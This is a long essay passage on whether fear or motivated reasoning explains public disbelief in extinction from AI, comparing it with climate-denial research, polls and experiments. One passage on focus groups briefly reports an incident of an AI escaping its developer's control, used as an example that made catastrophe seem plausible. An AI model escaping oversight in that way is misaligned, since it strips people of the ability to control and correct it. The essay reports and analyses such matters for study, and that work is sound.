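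In the review by Hornsey and colleagues, trust in scientists predicted belief in climate change slightly better than political party did. *Partisanship overcomes framing in shaping solar geoengineering perceptions* varied who gave Americans information about solar geoengineering (cooling the Earth by reflecting sunlight). Republicans trusted the speaker 34 percent more when the speaker belonged to their party, and Democrats 28 percent more. Whether the speaker was a researcher or a podcaster affected their trust far less.

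People who reject a message to protect their identity should resist good evidence from the other side, while people who have merely heard different things should respond to it. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* told more than 10,000 people how many scientists agree. Their beliefs shifted slightly toward the consensus, and the message worked best on people less familiar with it, including people on the right and people with little trust in climate scientists. *The differential impact of climate interventions along the political divide* describes earlier studies in which learning of the consensus barely changed skeptics' support for climate action or even reduced it. But those studies measured support for action rather than beliefs, and the 27-country study also found no direct effect on support.

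Motives could still affect the earlier step of deciding whom to trust. The second neighbour may distrust climate scientists because he dislikes their conclusions, in which case he is reasoning correctly from a wishful starting point. Some people may also answer survey questions to show which side they are on. Spampatti, Hahnel and Brosch (2024), in *Conservatives are less accurate than liberals at recognizing false climate statements*, studied people in 12 countries and found that conservatives more often accepted false statements that favoured delaying climate action. They listed such "expressive" answers, partisan bias and motivated reasoning as possible causes, but did not choose between them.

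### Twenty dollars for the climate

Researchers can't randomly assign people's party affiliation, but they can give some people a reason to feel guilty and compare them with others. Stoetzer and Zimmermann (2024) did this with 4,000 American adults in *A representative survey experiment of motivated climate change denial*, to test whether people deny climate change to excuse their own behaviour, such as driving a large car or taking long flights.

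One group of participants chose whether to keep $20 or let it go to a charity that fights climate change. They then got a surprise question about how many out of 100 climate scientists doubt that human activity is the main cause of global warming. They could earn up to $4 for an answer close to the result of a real survey. A high number would make those who felt bad about keeping the money feel better. A control group answered the same question after dividing $20 between two climate charities, so they had nothing to excuse. A computer picked one participant in ten to be paid for one of these decisions.

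About 41 percent of the people who could take the money took it. But as a group, the people who had that option guessed that 33.3 scientists in 100 had doubts, compared with 35.6 in the control group. Stoetzer and Zimmermann had predicted a difference in the opposite direction, and this one, at 2.2 points, was small enough to be due to chance. The margin of error ran from 5.3 points below the control group to 0.8 points above it, so any average effect in the predicted direction was probably less than one point.

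Instead of guessing a number, a second pair of groups chose between a video that followed the science and one that played down climate change. About half of each group chose the slanted video: 49.7 percent of those who could have taken the money and 51.5 percent of the control group. People in a final group knew about the videos before they decided about the money, so they could count on having an excuse. They took the money slightly more often, 44 percent compared with 41 percent, but the difference could be due to chance.

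The randomly assigned chance to take the money did not increase demand for the slanted video, which shows that people were not choosing the video to excuse themselves. Those who took the money did choose it more often than those who left it, presumably because people who doubt climate change saw less point in giving to a climate charity. Similarly, a researcher who builds powerful AI and thinks it is safe may have talked himself into that belief, or he may have taken the job because he already held it.

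Political party made far more difference than temptation. In the control groups, Republicans' guesses of how many scientists in 100 had doubts were 13 higher than Democrats' guesses, and 60 percent of Republicans chose the slanted video, compared with 39 percent of Democrats. Stoetzer and Zimmermann suggest that people may not feel guilty enough about the climate to need an excuse, or that the wish to protect a political identity outweighs the wish to excuse oneself. On the second possibility, the University of Bonn (2024), where Zimmermann works, said that not believing in climate change may be part of how some people define themselves.

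Stoetzer and Zimmermann's experiment did not frighten anybody, so it tested a motive other than dread. Keeping $20 is a minor misdeed, and participants were asked what scientists think, which they could answer correctly while believing the scientists were wrong. There were also signs, though only in an unplanned analysis, that temptation lowered some participants' guesses, perhaps among those who had resisted it and felt virtuous. That would make the average a poor guide.

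### How large are the differences?

Voelkel, Willer and colleagues (2026), in *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages*, tested the ten most-cited messages on 13,544 Americans. Six shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points, and they worked about equally well on Republicans and Democrats. According to a summary of the megastudy, the best message raised belief in climate change by about 3 points, or 14 percent of the gap between the parties, which implies a gap of about 22 points.

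| Study | Comparison | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|
| Voelkel and colleagues | Belief among Democrats and Republicans | about 22 |
| Voelkel and colleagues | Belief with the best message and with none | 3.1 |
| Vlasceanu and colleagues | Belief with the best exercise and with none | 2.3 |
| Stoetzer and Zimmermann | Guesses by Republicans and Democrats | 13 |
| Stoetzer and Zimmermann | Guesses with and without a motive for excuses | −2.2, possibly chance |

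The comparison between these figures is lopsided, though it makes ideology look several times as important as anything experimenters have done to people's feelings. A party gap builds up over decades of conversations, news and elections, while an experimental message lasts a few minutes. In Reinhart and Pobis (2026), *How to Talk About Climate Change Across Political Divides*, Voelkel compares such a message to a single session of physical therapy. Years of dread might change beliefs in ways that no five-minute message can. The party gap also reflects all the differences between Republicans and Democrats, including whom they trust.

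The evidence that politics explains climate denial is much stronger than the evidence that fear does. Party, values and trust in scientists predict denial in large surveys from many countries. The main experiments supporting fear were small, and two of the researchers who ran them have called for them to be repeated. A doom-laden message tested in 63 countries did not lower average belief in climate change. Researchers have not settled whether ideology leads to denial by giving people motives to disbelieve or by affecting whom they trust. If it works through motives, the best-supported ones concern a person's group and the proposed remedies, and neither requires fear of climate change.

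The experiments are also more encouraging about persuasion than the surveys are. Hornsey and colleagues thought that political loyalty limited how much facts could persuade people. Ten years later, Voelkel and colleagues found that Republicans and Democrats responded similarly to most messages. But none of the ten messages increased donations to environmental groups, and the one that raised belief the most reduced them.

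### What carries over to AI

Americans have not divided along party lines over AI as they have over the climate. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. In earlier years, Republicans were more worried. *Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* also found conservatives more averse to AI, the reverse of the pattern for climate change. Pew asked about daily life rather than extinction, and did so before Coxon's resignation made extinction a national subject. But if party loyalty were already shaping views of AI as it shapes views of the climate, a one-point gap would be very surprising.

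Party identity therefore can't explain much of the public's disbelief in extinction by AI, but other identities might. An engineer who takes pride in technology has a reason to reject the warning, and so does someone who sees herself as too hard-headed to fall for science fiction.

Solution aversion probably carries over better. People who warn of extinction by AI often want governments to restrict or halt the most powerful systems. Investors who hate regulation may doubt the danger because they dislike that remedy, just as Republicans in Campbell and Kay's study doubted the warming. Researchers could test this by giving everyone the same case for the danger but proposing a government ban to some and company-funded safety research to others. If investors who hate regulation trust the writer equally in both versions but give a lower estimate of the danger when the remedy is a ban, they are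 reacting to the ban.

The word "denial" is the part of the climate comparison that fits disbelief in AI extinction least well. A person who thinks the climate isn't changing rejects temperature measurements and the view of almost every scientist in the field, whereas some eminent AI researchers, such as LeCun, agree with Ruth.

Disagreement among experts also makes trust more important. Ruth can't check a climate model or the arguments about AI herself, but on climate she can go by what nearly all scientists think. On AI she has to decide which scientists to believe. When a man who works at an AI company warns against his own industry, she has to judge whether that makes him more credible or whether he is advertising the industry's power. She could decide that he is advertising without being frightened, and her estimate would then hardly move, like the second neighbour's.

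For now, politics interferes less with research on fear of AI than it ever did with research on fear of climate change. If a country's political parties took sides on AI risk, researchers would struggle to tell whether a frightened person dismissed the danger to ease her fear or to agree with her party.

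## What surveys and experiments show about fear and belief in AI extinction

Polls suggest that disbelief in AI extinction is less common than people who attribute it to fear tend to assume. In October 2025, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that AI would destroy humanity at some point in the future. Fifty-three percent called it likely, including 20 percent who called it very likely. Thirty-two percent thought it not very likely, and 14 percent thought it not likely at all.

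People may not hold these opinions very firmly. In the same survey, only 47 percent expected AI to have a mostly negative effect on humanity, so at least a few of those who thought AI would probably destroy humanity did not expect its effect to be mostly negative. The question about extinction also set no deadline, so a respondent could call extinction likely with the year 2500 in mind and still reject a scientist's claim that it may come within ten years.

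In a Politico poll run during the debate of September 2026, 17 percent of Americans called the risk that AI would destroy humanity almost certain, and 20 percent called it seriously high, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Anket*. The Turkish news agency reported in its headline that most Americans think AI could one day destroy humanity. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) described the same poll as a measure of fear. But people who rate a risk as high may not be afraid of it, and the fear explanation depends on that difference.

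### Likelihood, worry and priority

Many polls measure how worried people are, or how much they want done, rather than how likely they think extinction is. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked about worry. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) cites a poll that asked American voters how much priority the issue should get. Trippenbach and colleagues describe a survey that asked about 10,000 people in the United States and four European countries to compare AI with other problems.

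| What people judged | Poll | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How likely AI is to destroy humanity at some point | Yahoo/YouGov, October 2025 | 53% likely |
| Concern that future AI could threaten human survival | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 73% concerned |
| Whether reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority | YouGov, July 2023 | 70% agreed |
| How important AI is compared with other problems | Five-country survey, June 2025 | Below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment |

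Concern, like a high "risk" rating, may reflect how terrible an outcome would be rather than how likely it is. Ruth's neighbour could put the chance of extinction at 20 percent and still be unconcerned because he sees nothing he can do. Answers also depend on the wording. In YouGov's survey about technology in general, only 41 percent were concerned that some technology would end the human race, although AI is itself a technology. Quinnipiac asked about the weaker claim that AI "could potentially threaten human survival", and some respondents may have been thinking of people misusing AI. When asked which worried them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to do harm and 33 percent chose AI agents acting on their own.

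People's answers about priority also depend on whether they have to compare AI with other problems. They can agree that preventing extinction should be a priority without making anything else less of one, but ranking AI above war or unemployment means putting those problems lower.

The fear explanation concerns only how likely people think extinction is, so it has to account for the 47 percent who thought in 2025 that AI was unlikely to destroy humanity. The 14 percent who ruled it out are the most likely to have done so out of fear, because feelings respond so weakly to probability that only complete denial would bring much relief. A larger group calls extinction likely or worrying but still ranks AI below other problems. Their inaction may need explaining, but they do believe there is a danger.

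Belief and worry also do not seem to have fallen as the warnings became louder. In a 2023 survey, YouGov found that 44 percent thought AI at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, though it worded the question differently from the 2025 survey. Worry has risen among liberals since 2023 and stayed level among conservatives, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. If frightening news mostly produced denial, we would expect belief and worry to fall. But AI became much more capable over those years, which could have raised belief even if fear kept some people from believing.

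### A frightening article and a hopeful one

The experiment that comes closest to testing the fear explanation was done for a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford. Johanna, who described the results on the Effective Altruism Forum, randomly assigned 1,200 Americans to read a frightening article about AI, a hopeful one, a mixture of the two, or nothing. All three articles explained that AI was advancing quickly and that future systems could cause a catastrophe if people misused them or lost control of them. The frightening article described only the dangers, the hopeful one emphasized promising work on reducing them, and the mixed one started out frightening but ended hopefully.

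Participants reported how the article had made them feel and then rated the risk to humanity's existence from 1 (extremely low) to 7 (extremely high). They also estimated how likely such a catastrophe was within five and ten years. On all measures, the frightening article raised perceived risk the most, followed by the mixed article and then the hopeful one.

The frightening article cut the share of "extremely low" ratings to a third of the control group's, though it should have raised that share if dread drives people into complete denial. It also raised the share of "extremely high" ratings from 2 to 9 percent, or from about 6 people to about 27 if the four groups were the same size.

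Readers found the frightening article less credible, which partly offset its effect. The lower credibility is the best sign of defensiveness in the research on AI. A frightened reader may look for reasons to distrust the writer, as Witte's theory of fear appeals would predict. But a calm reader might also distrust an article that covers only the dangers, because it looks one-sided.

The experiment can't isolate the effect of fear, because the articles differed in content as well as tone. Suppose the arguments in the frightening article would have raised Ruth's estimate by 8 points if she had read them calmly, but dread lowered it by 3, for a net rise of 5. Her estimate would also rise by 5 if the arguments alone would have raised it by 2 and fear added 3. The experiment would give the same result in both cases, even though fear made her underestimate the danger in the first and left her more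 worried than the arguments warrant in the second.

Comparing the frightening article with the hopeful one doesn't remove this problem, because people who read about promising safety work have a good reason to lower their estimate of the risk. The more frightened readers did rate the risk higher, but they may have been frightened because the article convinced them.

The other results also count against the idea that people turn away from the subject. Readers of the frightening article and readers of the hopeful one both said they were more likely than the control group to look for information about the risks and to start a conversation about them, though nobody checked whether they acted on these intentions. The frightening article also raised support for a six-month pause in some AI development more than the other articles did. All three articles raised support for regulation, and the differences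 between them were small enough to be due to chance.

The author, who had not run a study of this kind before, urges caution about the results because the study tested too many things without firm hypotheses and choosing the statistical analysis was difficult. Each tone also had only one article, so some other feature of the writing could have affected the results. The write-up is undated, but the questions follow polls from 2023, so the data are probably from 2023 or 2024. Many participants may have been new to the argument, which is far less likely to be true of Americans now.

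### Headlines about catastrophe

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi reached a similar result in Zurich experiments with over 10,000 people, published in April 2025. Some participants saw headlines about AI as a catastrophic threat, while others read about present harms such as discrimination and misinformation, or about the benefits of AI (University of Zurich, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*).

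Hoes and Gilardi studied whether talk of extinction distracts people from harms that AI already causes. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people attribute human qualities to AI, reports that headlines about catastrophe raised participants' concern about catastrophic risks without reducing their concern about present ones.

If alarming headlines usually provoked denial, concern about catastrophe should have stayed level or fallen. But these headlines also gave people information, so the experiments have the same weakness as the one at Oxford. Headlines are also only mildly frightening, and someone who shrugs one off might react differently to an hour-long argument that her children will be killed.

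### Why extinction comes last in a message test

Trippenbach and colleagues found that extinction was the least effective theme for getting Americans to act on AI. Campaigners could mistake this for evidence that people can't bear to think about extinction. The researchers wrote 18 short messages, three on each of six themes: jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction, and existential risk. They asked 1,063 people 15 questions each. Each question showed four messages, and people picked the ones most and least likely to make them do something such as sign a petition or contact a representative.

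Messages about jobs and children did best. Existential risk had the lowest average and came last or second to last in most groups. It did slightly better among people aged 18 to 24, who ranked it fourth out of six.

This method measures only how messages compare with one another. A respondent has to call one of the 18 messages the strongest and another the weakest, even if all of them make her want to contact her representative or none of them move her at all.

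People can also rank extinction last for different reasons. Ruth might do so because she thinks it won't happen. A colleague might think it quite likely but see no way a petition could stop it. Another might find the subject so upsetting that he would rather sign a petition about schools. All three would give the same answer, and the test included no questions about how likely they thought extinction was or how much it frightened them.

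Disbelief is a poor explanation for much of the result. Trippenbach and colleagues collected their answers on 20 and 21 October 2025, two days before YouGov began a survey in which 53 percent of Americans called the destruction of humanity likely. Many of the people who found extinction the least motivating theme must therefore have come from a public that mostly thought it likely.

With only three messages per theme, one clumsy message can also lower the theme's average considerably. In the mental health theme, a message about AI as a therapist did so badly that the average would have been neutral without it. Trippenbach and colleagues made the messages similar in length and argue that the theme mattered more than the tactic, but a better message about extinction might have ranked higher.

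### What happened when people heard the case in person

In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Trippenbach and colleagues expected most of the public to dismiss the message in the book's title. After the talk, Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments.

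About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered the same questions before and after. Kestin and Soares asked them to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. The average estimate rose from 50.5 to 56.9 percent. Twenty-nine people raised their estimate, 6 lowered it, and 54 kept it the same.

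People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates the most. Of the 15 who had heard or read only a little about it, 9 raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, 2 lowered their estimates and none raised them. Overall, people became more confident in their estimates.

The newcomers did not behave like people protecting themselves from a terrible idea, but they had chosen to spend an evening on a book with "Everyone Dies" in its title, and anyone who avoids such subjects would have stayed at home. Forty people answered only the first survey, and some of them may have left because they disliked what they heard. Soares was studying the effect of his own talk, and the audience may have felt some pressure to agree with him, though the survey was anonymous. Kestin and Soares did not measure fear, so we can't tell whether the people who raised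 their estimates were the frightened ones.

Focus groups held that summer offer a more specific reason for disbelief. The research firm Engagious tested arguments for AI safety rules on groups of conservative and liberal men and women (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). One argument, tested in July, was that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

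For the August groups, Engagious replaced the famous names with an account of OpenAI's escaped AI and the Hugging Face hack. Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Engagious reports that these participants found catastrophic risks plausible, whereas the earlier groups had seen them as conjecture and fearmongering.

Horror and belief increased together, but if fear were causing the disbelief, we would expect a more horrifying message to strengthen it. The July participants seem to have doubted the danger because nobody had given them an example of it. However, the August groups were small, they heard a script that differed in other ways, and Engagious was looking for a message that would win support for regulation. Engagious reports no figures for how far opinions moved. In July, it found that people supported the proposed rules whether or not they worried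 about catastrophe, so disbelief was not holding back their support.

### Are anxious people the ones who disbelieve?

Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano surveyed 402 Americans in June 2023, some of whom had just spent at least ten minutes talking to a chatbot. *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that lonelier people and those who scored higher on neuroticism, a tendency toward anxiety and other negative emotions, took a darker view of AI's effect on the world. People with more self-esteem and better social skills were more optimistic. These results are closer to the reverse of what we might expect if dread produced disbelief, since easily frightened people would then disbelieve more.

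The survey included statements such as "I worry that AI will take over the world". Anxious people are more likely to agree with almost any sentence that begins "I worry", however likely they think the event is, so the result is better evidence about worry than about belief. As with the nuclear surveys, some anxious people may also have already calmed themselves by denying the danger. The article appeared in 2026, but its headline describes opinions from three years earlier, when most participants disagreed with the gloomiest statements.

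In a study by the website Clearer Thinking, 403 Americans rated their concern about 16 issues, from deepfakes to superintelligence, in October 2025 (Travis M., *Study Report*). People who worried about one issue tended to worry about the others, and a single general factor accounted for about half of the variation in their answers. Someone's concern about superintelligence may reflect a broad unease about AI more than any judgment about extinction. How much people said they knew about AI did not predict how worried they were. Participants were not asked how likely any of the 16 was, so the study can't test the fear explanation.

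Exposure to the arguments may matter more than knowledge of AI in general. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) cites a 2025 survey by Severin Field, which found that experts disagreed partly because some had encountered the main ideas in AI safety more than others. Field also found two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they can't. An engineer might doubt the danger simply because she has never read the case for it. A defender of the fear explanation could reply that she hasn't read it because she dreads what it says, and we can't determine which is true from a survey of who has read what.

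### The missing study

The table shows how far each kind of study gets toward testing whether fear causes disbelief:

| Study | What the researchers compared | What they measured | Test of the fear explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford experiment | Frightening, hopeful and mixed articles, and none | Emotions, perceived risk and likelihood | Direct, but content varied along with fear |
| Hoes and Gilardi | Headlines about catastrophe, present harms and benefits | Concern | Indirect |
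| Kestin and Soares | The same people before and after a talk | Probability and confidence | Indirect |
| Engagious | Two rounds of focus groups | Reactions to a script | Indirect |
| Guingrich and Graziano | People with different personalities | Attitudes and worry | Indirect |
| Travis M. | People with different backgrounds | Concern | None |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Eighteen messages | Which message would prompt action | None |

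The polls also don't test whether dread leads people to disbelieve in extinction from AI, because they only measure how many people believe or worry. No experiment so far appears to have varied people's fear of extinction from AI while giving everyone the same reasons to believe in it, and then tracked their beliefs over time.

Engelmann and colleagues solved a similar problem with their striped patterns. Everyone saw the same stripes, and only the meaning of a left or right tilt changed. Researchers could do something similar with AI by giving everyone the same argument that AI will escape human control within twenty years. They would then randomly assign each person one of three assumptions about what happens next:

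1. The AI kills everyone.
2. The AI leaves people alone, and their lives go on much as before.
3. The AI cures every disease and lets people live for centuries.

Everyone would then estimate how likely AI is to escape control within twenty years. The assumptions give no evidence about this, so any difference between the groups must come from how people respond to them. Suppose people told that the AI leaves them alone put the chance at 30 percent on average. If people told that it kills everyone averaged 22 percent, dread would seem to have lowered their estimates by 8 points. If they averaged 38 percent, dread would seem to have raised them.

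The assumption about miracle cures is included because people may reject an argument with an outlandish conclusion even if it doesn't scare them. If that group also said 22 percent, the strangeness of the outcome would explain the low estimates better than fear would.

This design measures belief in a loss of control, which is only one step on the way to extinction. In a companion experiment, researchers could ask about extinction itself after presenting everyone with the same words in different forms, for example read aloud in a flat voice or accompanied by ominous music and pictures of empty cities. People may trust a lurid presentation less, which was also a problem in the Oxford experiment, so the researchers would need to ask how credible the presentation seemed and preferably test several of each kind.

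Both experiments would need separate questions about fear and belief. *Orchestrating GenAI for Interdisciplinary Research* (2026) includes a questionnaire with a suitable pair, "I fear artificial intelligence" and "Artificial intelligence will destroy humankind", each rated from 1 to 10. Asking for the probability of extinction by a given date would be better than the second item, because people can agree strongly with a statement without having a particular likelihood in mind. Researchers should also record each person's estimate before the experiment, because many participants who start near zero would hide an effect in the rest.

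The experiment would have to be large. If people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 points, 300 people per group would usually be enough to detect a 7-point difference between two groups, but often not enough to detect a 3-point difference. Detecting a 3-point difference reliably would require nearly 1,600 people per group, plus extra participants to make up for those who drop out before the follow-up.

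The researchers should measure fear and belief right after participants read the text, then measure belief again about a month later. A frightened reader may at first give a high estimate of the risk because she is still upset. Denial could take longer, as she goes back to work and finds reasons to think the writer exaggerated. The researchers could put the later questions in a survey that seems to be about something else, to keep participants from repeating their earlier answers.

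If the frightened group's estimates fell over that month, the cause could be forgetting rather than denial. The calm group read the same argument and should forget it at about the same rate, so if both groups returned to their original estimates, forgetting would explain the fall. The fear explanation would gain support if the frightened group's estimates ended up below the calm group's, especially if they fell most among the people who had been most frightened.

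## The opposite claim: that fear or fascination produces belief in doom

Critics of the warnings argue that people believe in extinction by AI because they are anxious, because they have learned from films to expect killer machines, because their friends all talk about it, or because an approaching end makes the present feel important. They often also accuse AI companies of encouraging talk of extinction because it helps the companies raise money.

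### Fascination, company and money

Hamiel attributes the belief mainly to fascination and little to fear, writing that "people love science fiction tales, especially dystopias". Hamiel argues that people who watch films about murderous robots come away thinking that they understand the danger and that it is fairly likely. They suspend their disbelief for the story, and many never recover it. Hamiel adds that those who spread the warnings live in bubbles, where they hear mostly from one another, and say ever more alarming things to keep their audience.

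Hamiel also argues that a company gains financially by hinting that its product could wipe out humanity, because "powerful AI is profitable AI". If Sam Altman of OpenAI makes that suggestion and Dario Amodei of Anthropic doesn't, OpenAI seems to have the better models, so each has a reason to match the other.

The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* (2026), argues that the industry imposed the story on everyone else, "capitalising on a long cultural history of narratives about 'intelligent machines'". He accuses the leaders of these companies of vanity rather than anxiety. He thinks they now seem to believe their own myth, in which AI is so dangerous because only their special genius could have produced it. In an earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), Ball argues that working in the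 industry makes people less reliable judges of it, since most of their predictions have been wrong.

Bender, Hanna and Muldowney (2026) emphasize group life instead. In *What To Read To Stay Grounded Amidst AI Doomerism*, they describe a subculture within the industry that fervently believes it is building a machine god, possibly a malevolent one. They call people who predict doom and people who promise paradise two sides of the same coin, because both think autonomous and powerful AI is inevitable.

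Unlike the psychological charges, the commercial charge is about what people say rather than what they believe, since an executive can advertise a danger he doesn't believe in. His motive may explain where Ruth's neighbour, who owns no shares and lies awake worrying about AI, heard the story, but it doesn't explain the worry. The commercial charge also doesn't easily explain why some employees resign and accuse their employer of gambling with people's lives. Hamiel replies that the companies have not tried to silence or contradict Coxon, but a company whose staff shared Coxon's worry would not contradict him either.

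Hamiel also complains that people who predict extinction never specify how it would happen, and that they seize on tiny probabilities because nobody can rule them out. If these objections are right, they are reasons to doubt the warnings even when the people issuing them are calm and disinterested.

### Prophecies that failed

Those who attribute belief in doom to fear or fascination often argue that people have always predicted the end of the world. The Irish Times' *AI apocalypse?* (2026) calls such predictions one of humanity's oldest catch cries. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) says the demand for technological apocalypses is much greater than the supply, and lists recent predictions of doom, including from nuclear war, pollution, overpopulation and global warming.

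The list shows that people often predict disaster, but not that they do so because they enjoy it or need it. People who feared nuclear weapons in 1962, for example, had reason to. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims*, an essay that began as work for a religious studies class, makes a more cautious claim. Its author is 95 percent sure that predictions of an AI apocalypse resemble religious narratives and that this should make them somewhat less credible, but is unsure how much less.

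The resemblance to earlier prophecies of the end may also be weaker than it looks. According to *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral* (Torres, 2026), virtually everyone in the West believed for nearly all of its history that humanity was indestructible. Most earlier prophets were therefore predicting something other than extinction, often a judgement that the faithful would survive. Torres uses "existential mood" to mean what people in a given period take for granted about whether humanity could die out, and how soon. Someone could absorb such a mood from the people around her without being an anxious person.

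The best-known study of a failed prophecy is *When Prophecy Fails* (1956), by the psychologist Leon Festinger and two colleagues. They sent observers into a small group led by a woman near Chicago who expected a great flood on 21 December 1954 and a rescue by flying saucer. Festinger reported that when neither came, the most committed members held on to their beliefs and began trying to win converts. He attributed this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort of holding beliefs that conflict with each other or with what one has done. Members who had given up jobs and possessions could not easily admit they had done so for nothing.

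If Festinger's theory is right, a researcher who has staked his reputation on doom has a motive to keep predicting it after the date he named has passed. But Festinger's study of a doomsday group is poor evidence for the theory. In 2025 Thomas Kelly used newly opened archives to argue that the group had sought converts well before the predicted date and that its members abandoned their beliefs soon after it. He also found that the study's observers had interfered in the group's affairs.

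### A survey of beliefs about the end

Matthew Billet and three other psychologists have studied belief in the end of the world among ordinary people. *End of world beliefs are common, diverse, and predict how people perceive* (2026) reports six pilot studies with 2,079 people in the United States and Canada, followed by a survey of 1,409 Americans. The pilots produced a questionnaire of 25 items that measures five things:

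- how soon the person expects the end
- whether humans will cause it
- whether a divine or supernatural force will cause it
- how much influence the person feels she has over it
- whether it will ultimately be good or bad

*Nearly A Third Of Americans Believe That The World Will End* (Felton, 2026) reports that 28.9 percent of respondents in the main survey agreed that the world would end in their lifetime. The researchers deliberately recruited Catholics, mainline Protestants, evangelicals, Jews, Muslims and nonreligious people, so the figure may not match the country as a whole. However, StudyFinds' *Doomsday Believers No Longer Fringe* (2026) reports that in national polls, 29 to 39 percent of Americans say they are living in the end times.

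These people don't all expect extinction. Billet told DW's *American apocalypse* (2026) that some mean the death of everyone, others the collapse or transformation of civilization, and others the destruction of the planet by something like a comet.

Each participant then read about one of five kinds of global risk, chosen at random: economic, environmental, geopolitical, societal or technological. They rated how severe it was and how much of it they could tolerate. They also said whether they would support three extreme responses: spending 10 percent of the country's GDP on the problem, imposing martial law, and overthrowing the government and social order. The table combines results from Petrova (2026), in *Apocalyptic views are surprisingly common among Americans*, and from UC Irvine's *Apocalypse now?*, a press release from Billet's university:

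| Belief about the end | How people who held it more strongly responded to global risks |
|---|---|
| It is near | Saw them as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| Humans will cause it | Saw them as more severe and supported extreme action more |
| A divine force will cause it | Supported extreme action less |
| I have some influence over it | Supported extreme action more |
| It will ultimately be good | Tolerated the risks more and supported extreme action more |

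StudyFinds reports that these beliefs accounted for about 15 percent of the variation in how severe people thought the risks were and 16 percent of the variation in how much risk they would tolerate.

These results combine all five kinds of risk. Only about 280 people would have answered about technology, and that category covered disinformation as well as AI. Billet told DW that people who expect the end in their lifetime see risks such as AI as more severe and fear them more. But the survey is much better evidence about global threats in general than about AI.

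Critics could take the survey as support, since it suggests that people who expect the world to end also take particular threats more seriously. But concern about a particular threat could instead produce the general expectation. Someone who believes that AI or nuclear war will kill everyone will naturally say that the end is near and that humans will cause it.

Two other results count against versions of the opposite explanation. Beliefs about the end of the world were still linked to views of risk after the researchers controlled for neuroticism, so general anxiety does not account for the links. Nonreligious people also scored lowest on expecting the end soon, whereas we might expect higher scores if people who had lost their religion commonly needed a secular apocalypse to replace it. A small group in the AI industry could still be an exception.

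### How an ending can comfort people

Belief in an approaching end may frighten some people and comfort others. Billet told DW that people who believe they have a role in the apocalypse, and that a utopia will follow, can tolerate threats that distress everyone else. Unlike defensive pessimists, they look forward to what comes after the disaster.

This hope is clearest among religious believers. *Towards an understanding of the impact of micro- and macro-manifestations of religiosity* describes a study of mostly young evangelical students for whom the apocalypse meant a chance of renewal rather than outright destruction. It also describes mixed evidence on how such beliefs affect attitudes to the climate. In Billet's survey, evangelicals and Muslims saw the end of the world more positively than nonreligious people did.

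Billet and his colleagues could not explain why people who thought the end of the world would be good also supported drastic action against global threats. Religious fundamentalism and conspiratorial thinking did not account for it. Overthrowing the social order was one of the three actions in the study, and it may appeal in itself to people who look forward to a new world.

Extinction by AI offers no such aftermath, because nobody would be left to enjoy it. But people who fear it often think that AI could also bring enormous benefits. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, describes the dream that technology will extend life and free the mind from the body. A researcher who thinks that the work of a few hundred people will decide between that future and extinction may find her life more meaningful than before, because she has a role to play and a possible utopia to work toward. That sense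 of meaning could be a motive for believing in the danger. It could equally help someone who believes for other reasons to cope, and we can't tell which from Billet's survey.

### Levy's test for real belief

In *Dreaming of the End of the World* (2024), the philosopher Neil Levy argues that our fascination with apocalypse should make us somewhat wary of predictions of catastrophe. If people enjoy stories about the end of the world, they may find factual claims about it more attractive than they should.

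But Levy argues that many people who enjoy such claims don't really believe them, because they accept very weak evidence and don't act on what they say. They watch a programme about aliens building the pyramids, become absorbed in it as they would in a novel, and may even say they believe it. In a poll taken in May 2012, 8 percent of people around the world said the apocalypse would come that December, when a cycle of the Mayan calendar ended, but few of them seem to have taken out large loans expecting never to repay them.

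Climate scientists, by contrast, gather evidence carefully under hostile scrutiny, and some are so worried that they have decided not to have children. Levy concludes that fascination does little to explain why they expect catastrophe.

Apocalyptic movements have had sincere believers too, but Levy thinks such believers were always few. Thousands of Americans joined the Millerites, who expected Christ to return in the 1840s, but there are only a few reports, mostly anecdotal, of members abandoning their businesses. Similarly, the biologist Paul Ehrlich's predictions of mass starvation were famous, but relatively few experts accepted them.

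By Levy's standard, most Americans who say AI will probably destroy humanity may not fully believe it. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) notes that in the survey where 53 percent said so, 85 percent of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. It describes people who read Hubinger's estimate and, within the hour, asked a chatbot to draft an email.

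Levy's test is less decisive here than it was in 2012, though. Someone who is certain that the world will end in December has no use for a pension. But someone who puts the chance of extinction within ten years at 10 percent should keep saving and avoid loans she can't repay, because she thinks there is a 90 percent chance it won't happen. Giving up chatbots wouldn't noticeably reduce the danger either. She can sincerely believe in the danger and still live an ordinary life, so the test works best on people who have some power over AI or who think extinction is much more likely.

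### Researchers who left

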